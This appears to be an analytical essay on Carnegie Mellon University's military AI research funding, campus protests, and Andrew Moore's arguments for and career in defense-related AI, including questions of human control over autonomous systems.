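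In March 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, held meetings and a public listening session at Carnegie Mellon while drafting ethical principles for military AI. David Danks, the head of the philosophy department, co-hosted the event, the second of three around the country. In *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (Maderer 2019), an interview the university published, Danks argued that researchers could help the military act more ethically, but only if they were involved. He accepted that this involvement could make the university complicit in abuses, and said that the involvement therefore needed oversight.

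Danks was less worried about robot soldiers than about a commander who bombs a hospital because software mislabeled it. He said he would be "shocked" if a misclassification had not already led to a bombing. His concern applied directly to the imagery software being developed at NREC.

The listening session let critics speak to the Pentagon but had no power over what Carnegie Mellon agreed to do. An ethics committee could have reviewed projects and advised against some of them. Jahanian offered a conversation instead, which falls short of the oversight Danks considered necessary.

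Five years later, Kerwin told PublicSource that the university does not conduct weapons research. Pollak pointed to Gladiator, a robot that NREC developed for the Office of Naval Research in 2005. It carried machine guns and smoke grenade launchers. In 2024 PublicSource found an award of more than $13 million for threat-recognition tools that could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability." It also found about $14 million for the autonomous delivery of battlefield trauma care and for portable artificial lung support. Kerwin's statement may hold if weapons research means designing guns and explosives, but it is misleading if the term also covers software that helps soldiers find targets.

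### Whether the money shapes the research

The Pentagon provided about 43 percent of the $466 million that Carnegie Mellon spent on research in fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2024 it supplied $214 million, or about 60 percent, of the university's federal money, according to ArcaMax. A university this dependent on one sponsor might drift toward that sponsor's interests even if no one orders it to.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman looked for signs of this in the Pentagon's grant solicitations, the public notices that invite researchers to propose projects. Sireesh Gururaja was at Carnegie Mellon. The team started with 46,175 federal solicitations from late 2007 to late 2023, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and narrowed these to 7,187 PDF documents. To help them choose which documents to read closely, they built a searchable database, grouped notices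 that recurred from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics.

Widder and colleagues mainly criticized the distinction between basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, and applied research. Some academics are willing to take military money for basic research but not for applied research. Widder and colleagues found that calls for basic research often described military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, invited "blue sky" research but required a connection to long-term national security needs, and its aims included training students for the defense workforce. In a call for basic research on laser sensing, the Army suggested that the results could support artillery targeting.

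The study also found a pattern it calls "one small problem." A solicitation praises a technique, identifies a weakness that would matter in combat, and asks for research to fix it. For instance, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had mastered chess and Go but was of uncertain use for practical problems. Each success thus became a reason to fund more research. Influence ran both ways, since the Pentagon's solicitations also followed academic fashion. In 2017 and 2018 some solicitations cited deep learning's "crippling fragility," and several barred proposals that used it. By 2024 AI appeared even in the fellowship's sections on neuroscience and materials science.

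This is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, and it weakens the idea that basic research is free of military purpose. It has some bearing on the $72 million agreement behind the Army task force, which paid for fundamental research that scientists could publish. A sponsor can still have a military purpose when the published results are available to everyone.

The study is much weaker evidence of what the money did to researchers. A solicitation describes work an agency hopes to buy. It does not show which proposals won, whether the winners changed their plans or only added a paragraph about soldiers, or whether the results were ever used in a weapon. The authors did not study the awarded contracts, and they describe their analysis as indicative, not comprehensive. They chose which documents to read closely, so their examples do not show how common such language is. They also had a clear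 point of view. In the acknowledgments, they thank Carnegie Mellon for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that inspired the paper. They disclose on the same page that military funding partly supports Gururaja's work, though not this project, so taking the money does not always silence criticism of it.

Nourbakhsh's career shows that a researcher can refuse military funding. His CREATE Lab, which designs technology for community use, forbids it and operates within the same Robotics Institute as NREC. The lab has had support from the Heinz Endowments, a Pittsburgh foundation that also funds PublicSource. One lab with a sympathetic local donor does not prove that the whole institute could do the same, and Nourbakhsh does not claim that it could. He also does not want the university to restrict defense funding, because other research can be harmful too. He would rather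 teach students to make their own moral judgments, and he has taught a course on technology and ethics for about 30 years.

Emelia Probasco, a veteran and researcher at Georgetown University, objects to rejecting all military funding. She told PublicSource that Pentagon money often supports health care, cybersecurity and basic science that have little to do with weapons, and that she thinks the world might be much worse if universities stayed out of defense research. This is a fair reply to activists who oppose all such funding, but it does not address the projects that are about finding targets.

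### Later protests

After 2019, campus activists focused much of their attention on the companies that recruit there. WESA's *Software Company's Recruitment Visit To CMU Met By Protestors* (2019) described a demonstration that October against Palantir, a software company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In February 2024, during the war in Gaza, dozens of people rallied against what they called a pipeline from Carnegie Mellon to the "war machine." Against Carceral Tech, one of the groups behind the rally, wanted the university to bar defense contractors from recruiting and speaking on campus. University survey data suggest that the pipeline is small, at least for first jobs, since less than 1 percent of the employed students who graduated between 2020 and 2023 started in the defense industry.

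The larger protests of recent years have had causes other than the Army's work at NREC. In early 2026 about 100 students demonstrated against ICE, according to Wolf's *Carnegie Mellon Sees New Levels of Student Activism Amidst "ICE Out" Movement*. One speaker criticized Palantir and Lockheed Martin, and a student group called BRICK was trying to keep military and surveillance companies out of job fairs. The Tartan had noticed "a rising trend of political involvement" at a university long known for its apolitical students. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Carnegie Mellon investigating students over Fence messages tied to Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2026), the university investigated several students that summer over messages on the Fence, which students traditionally paint. The messages were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and one of the students faced possible expulsion.

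Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to fellowships for senior officers at Carnegie Mellon and 21 other institutions from the fall of 2026, citing perceived bias at the schools, according to Aiken's *Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon*. The decision affected five military students at Carnegie Mellon. The university continued to pursue defense work, and in July 2026 it promoted its research and new partnerships at a defense summit at the Army War College, according to the university's *CMU Advances Defense Manufacturing and Military Education at Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit* (2026).

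## Moore's case for working with the military

Most of the students and professors who objected to the Army task force directed their complaints at Farnam Jahanian, the university's president. Moore had left Carnegie Mellon by then. But in his last two years as dean he had told senators and security specialists why the country's defense needed AI researchers, and he continued to make the case while at Google, at a military command and at his own company. He always spoke about military AI in general, and there is no known remark by him about the task force itself, so his views cannot be taken as an endorsement of it.

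### From the Senate to the CNAS task force

On November 30, 2016, Moore testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, at what The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) described as the first Senate hearing on AI. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, Moore (2016) focused on what he called an "international war for talent" and estimated that a computer science graduate with expert training in AI added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. Money like that drew professors into industry, and their departure meant fewer graduates later. He proposed multiyear "star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, more graduate fellowships, and efforts to attract students from abroad.

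He also told the senators that the country should be preparing a million high school students to join the AI industry, according to *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016). The figure isn't in his written testimony, so he probably gave it aloud. Defense was one of many uses for AI, along with medicine, farming and manufacturing. He argued that a larger workforce would leave more experts free for government needs, from veterans' hospitals to systems that protect soldiers. The Register quoted him as saying that AI was "available to the bad guys too" and that the United States should lead.

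A year later, on November 1, 2017, Moore gave the opening keynote at the *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* in Washington, held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy think tank. Business Insider later quoted several passages from a 2017 talk by Moore on global security, very probably this one. Moore said that autonomous drones could now watch "pretty much the whole world" if the country wanted and needed them to. He meant that the technology made this possible, not that anyone would want it. He also raised the idea of AI assistants that would help commanders see through the "fog of war" without swamping them with information. He returned to the threat as well, saying that if one of his "genius grad students" could build something quickly, "so can someone less desirable."

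On March 15, 2018, CNAS launched its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (the "CNAS task force"), co-chaired by Moore and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members included academics, people from technology companies, and an executive from BAE Systems. Carnegie Mellon had built navigation systems for BAE's armed vehicles. CNAS (2018) quoted Moore as saying that AI should empower people, not replace them, in a way that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human." According to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Moore could not attend that day's press briefing, so reporters there could not ask him what he meant.

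### Rivals and talent

Put together, these statements make a claim about rivals, a claim about talent and a promise of human control.

The evidence has mostly supported Moore's argument about rivals. Paul Scharre, the CNAS task force's executive director, pointed out at the briefing that the Islamic State had already used small homemade drones carrying explosives. DARPA held a contest for automated hacking systems in 2016 and never repeated it, while China later ran at least seven, according to the Georgetown researcher Andrew Lohn at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022).

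But Moore was describing two dangers that call for different responses. In a contest with another state, the side with more experts may have the advantage. The lone programmer who builds something harmful is dangerous because expertise spreads, and a million more American students would do little to stop that person. The country needs defenses against such an attacker. Moore's argument supports research on those defenses much better than it supports watching the whole world by drone. He seems to have noticed this, since he called worldwide surveillance practical without calling it desirable.

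The reasoning is also circular. Work compared AI to the Space Race at the briefing, and an official in Beijing could reason the same way, so each side could cite the other's program as evidence for its own case. In his written testimony, Moore does not discuss agreements that might slow such a race.

The claim about talent was strongest in 2016, when Moore could credit North American professors and their students with deep learning, self-driving cars and much else. Even then, he worried about competition from industry. He told the senators that colleagues who used AI to build better prosthetic hands were struggling for funding, while companies offered start-up packages of $2 million to $3 million. In 2018, Work recalled that government laboratories had produced most of the advances behind guided weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, but said the AI revolution was taking place in American industry.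 Work's description fits AI2C, the Army task force's successor, better than Moore's does, since officers there built CamoGPT on technology companies' models.

Moore's view of the talent problem had shifted by May 2022, when he testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing as head of AI at Google Cloud. "We are ahead. We are losing ground," he said of the country's position, but he no longer focused mainly on elite researchers. He said it served nobody if only about 100 new PhDs a year had these skills. He wanted tools simple enough for reservists, and people in uniform who could build a system against a new threat in less than a day. His "nightmare" was a government that responded to an attack by starting a procurement process to find a contractor.

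This is a good argument for teaching soldiers, which a university can do in a classroom. The AI Scholars program does roughly what Moore asked for. The argument gives less support to having university engineers build targeting software or to putting an Army office on university property.

### What the human would decide

Human authority, the issue that matters most to people who fear autonomous weapons, is the one Moore defined least. In 2016 he divided AI into two kinds. Cognitive assistants work with a person, as a phone does when it gives directions. Autonomous systems make low-level decisions alone, because nobody can step in. His examples included a car with half a second to react to a collision, and a group of satellites that has lost contact with the ground and must balance observation against protecting its sensors from an energy attack. Moore evidently did not think that a person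 should approve everything a machine does, even in a conflict. In 2022 he said of watching for millions of known cyberattacks every second that "you cannot possibly afford to use humans for that."

All this is compatible with his 2018 statement if "ultimate" authority means that people set the rules and can stop the machine. It could also mean that a commander approves each attack. Under the first reading, an officer might switch on a ship's automatic defenses and let them pick targets for an hour, which the second reading would not allow. The difference would matter in a hypothetical case Moore gave the senators, in which a single drone searches more than a trillion possible trajectories in a second before it attacks a battle fleet. A crew that had to approve every shot might be too slow to stop it. Moore used the example to explain the power of search and did not say who should authorize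 the fleet's response.

If he is right about rivals, the promise will be harder to keep. Work said in March 2018 that the Pentagon was "intent on trying to keep humans in the loop" but that some competitors might not want to. If those competitors field faster systems, every pause for human judgment becomes a greater disadvantage, and commanders will be tempted to shorten it.

Moore had worried in 2017 about giving commanders too much information, but an assistant that avoids this by leaving things out also determines what they will overlook. Giving a person the final say is a safeguard only if the software is reliable and the person has time to question it. Moore did take reliability seriously, calling in 2016 for a "science of safety, dependability, and trust" because the usual methods of checking software do not fully work on systems that keep learning.

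Moore also did not explain how a university should choose among military projects, though one of his examples shows why it might want a rule. He praised a Carnegie Mellon team, led by Rita Singh, that could describe a person's appearance and surroundings from a recording of their voice. The team had helped Coast Guard investigators pursue people who made hoax distress calls, and Moore said the same ability was useful to national intelligence. Many people who would accept its use against hoaxers would want to know whose voices an intelligence agency was analyzing. Moore called privacy a challenge and mentioned a new university ethics program funded by a gift from the law firm K&L Gates, but he did not say how to decide when to turn a sponsor down.

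A hearing on competitiveness and a press release were not the places to settle such questions, and the CNAS task force was a better one. Work wrote in June 2018 that its members wanted to debate the "acceptable boundaries" of AI in security (CNAS, 2018). But their subject was national policy, not what a university should accept.

### The return to Google

When Google announced in September 2018 that Moore would lead AI at its cloud business, Diane Greene, who ran that business, mentioned his deanship and his earlier years at the company. Business Insider reported that she did not mention the CNAS task force. Work, Moore's co-chair on the task force, had helped create Project Maven, which Google had agreed to leave three months earlier. A former Google employee told the outlet that the appointment was "like a punch in the face" to the more than 4,000 people who had signed the letter against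 Maven. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

This was one anonymous person who had already left, and it is unclear how many of the signatories felt the same way. The Next Web's *Google Cloud’s new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018) likewise connected Moore to Maven only through Work. Neither outlet reported that Moore had worked on the program. The Russian broadcaster RT raised a better question in an article republished as Eurasia Review's *Google Hires Head Of Major Defense Task Force*. Google had just promised not to build weapons, and RT suggested that Moore, if he kept both posts, should explain how he would keep them separate. The point is valid even though RT was hardly neutral, since it also called CNAS "relentlessly hawkish over Russia."

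A reader who knows that the Army put an AI task force in Pittsburgh could also easily take that headline to mean that Moore led it. The article is about the CNAS task force, a think-tank panel that studied policy. The Army task force did not yet exist when Google announced Moore's appointment, and Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley went on to lead it. The CNAS task force lasted until 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Moore had presumably given up his post there by August 2021, when CNAS (2021) announced that Sarah Sewall was joining Work as co-chair.

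### After Carnegie Mellon

Moore kept ties to the Pentagon while at Google. In November 2018 the Defense Department notified the Senate that he was one of its two appointees to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member advisory body, Inside Defense reported. The commission lists Defense Secretary James Mattis as his nominator. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was chair, and Robert Work was vice chair. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* noted that Google, which had just withdrawn from Maven, in effect had two representatives on the commission.

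Moore took his work for the commission seriously. In April 2019 its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, urged him to apply for a security clearance while the commission could offer him one, according to emails released by the privacy group EPIC (2020). Moore replied that he would like to help more fully and would keep a weekend free for the forms. That June he chaired a Pentagon meeting about government spending on AI research, especially for defense, according to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2020).

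At the 2022 hearing, Moore also described Google's work for the military. One of his favorite examples, in *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* (Moore, 2022), was a Navy project in which drones photographed ships, Google's software spotted corrosion in the pictures, and an analyst reviewed each alert and scheduled repairs. The work was far removed from weapons and kept a person in charge. He also recommended cloud services to the Pentagon and cited Google's own products, so he was addressing the senators as a supplier as well as an expert.

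His next post was closer to combat. On April 19, 2023, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, made him its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. His duties included helping its task force on unmanned systems, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). Moore called the command's mission "seriously inspiring." He had left some things vague in 2018, but he was now willing to advise people who planned and fought wars.

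In January 2023, three months before the appointment, Moore founded Lovelace AI in Pittsburgh, according to *A Calculated Decision*, a promotional profile by Queirós from 2025. The company's software combines satellite images, sensor readings and written reports for military commanders, investors and others. Moore had already described this idea in his 2022 statement, where he imagined an AI that joined separate databases on shipping containers and noticed the same metal alloy heading for one country through different ports.

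CENTCOM did not mention Lovelace when it announced Moore's appointment, although HSToday, a homeland security publication, later named both roles together. CENTCOM's adviser on data analytics was also the founder of a company offering data analysis to the military. None of these accounts indicates that CENTCOM bought anything from Lovelace. People with this kind of expertise often have commercial interests, but the announcement should have disclosed this one.

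Lovelace AI (2025) announced in May of that year that it had raised its first major investment, for defense and commercial uses. Queirós put the amount at $17.4 million. In the same profile, Moore said that AI offered "great opportunities for evil people" and that "we have to be ready to defeat them," a blunter version of his 2016 argument. He also set a new standard, saying that automation is responsible only where the AI does the right thing 99.99 percent of the time.

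That is one error in 10,000, far stricter than the 80 percent confidence Easley had mentioned for the Army task force's imagery software. Moore might reply that a person checks such results, so the software is an assistant and not automation, but the accuracy of the results would then depend on how well the person checks. In April 2026, Moore's company introduced its main product, Elemental, and advertised "over 99.5% entity accuracy" (Lovelace, 2026), a measure of whether the system correctly identifies the people and things in its data. At 99.5 percent, the product would make 50 times as many errors as Moore's standard allows. The two numbers measure different things, and Elemental supplies evidence for people and AI agents to use, with citations they can check. Still, it would be hard for a decision that rests on many such identifications to reach 99.99 percent accuracy.

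Moore's later statements use much the same language as those from 2018. At the product's launch, he said AI is useful in investigations "only if it unambiguously helps humans make better decisions." *Love Lace*, a 2026 profile by the Pittsburgh Technology Council, reports that the company has about 20 engineers and scientists, and that Moore wants to give decision makers, including military personnel, better information faster. In August the company formed an advisory board to help it find business in national security and finance (Lovelace, 2026). Moore had argued for military use of AI for six years before he had a company to promote, so he did not invent the argument to sell software, but since 2023 he has stood to profit if the Pentagon accepts it.

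### Moore and the Army task force

Moore has no documented role in bringing the Army task force to Pittsburgh. He could have had one, since the Army was planning the unit and choosing its location in the same months that he was handing over the deanship. NREC was part of his school, so he probably heard about the plan, and someone may well have asked for his opinion.

That falls far short of negotiating the arrangement. Moore was about to join a company that wanted to sell cloud services to government, so he would have been an awkward person to commit the university to a partnership with the Army. His nomination to the AI commission that autumn shows that he was well known at the top of the Pentagon, but Mattis nominated him, not the Army.

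The Army's practical reasons for choosing Carnegie Mellon, such as NREC's equipment, did not depend on Moore. In *Esper Visits Carnegie Mellon*, Esper credited progress there to Jahanian, the leaders of Army Futures Command and the Pittsburgh community. A short note of thanks leaves out many people, so Moore's absence from it proves little. If he did take part, the most likely evidence would be correspondence between the dean's office and the Army from late summer and autumn 2018, and none has surfaced.
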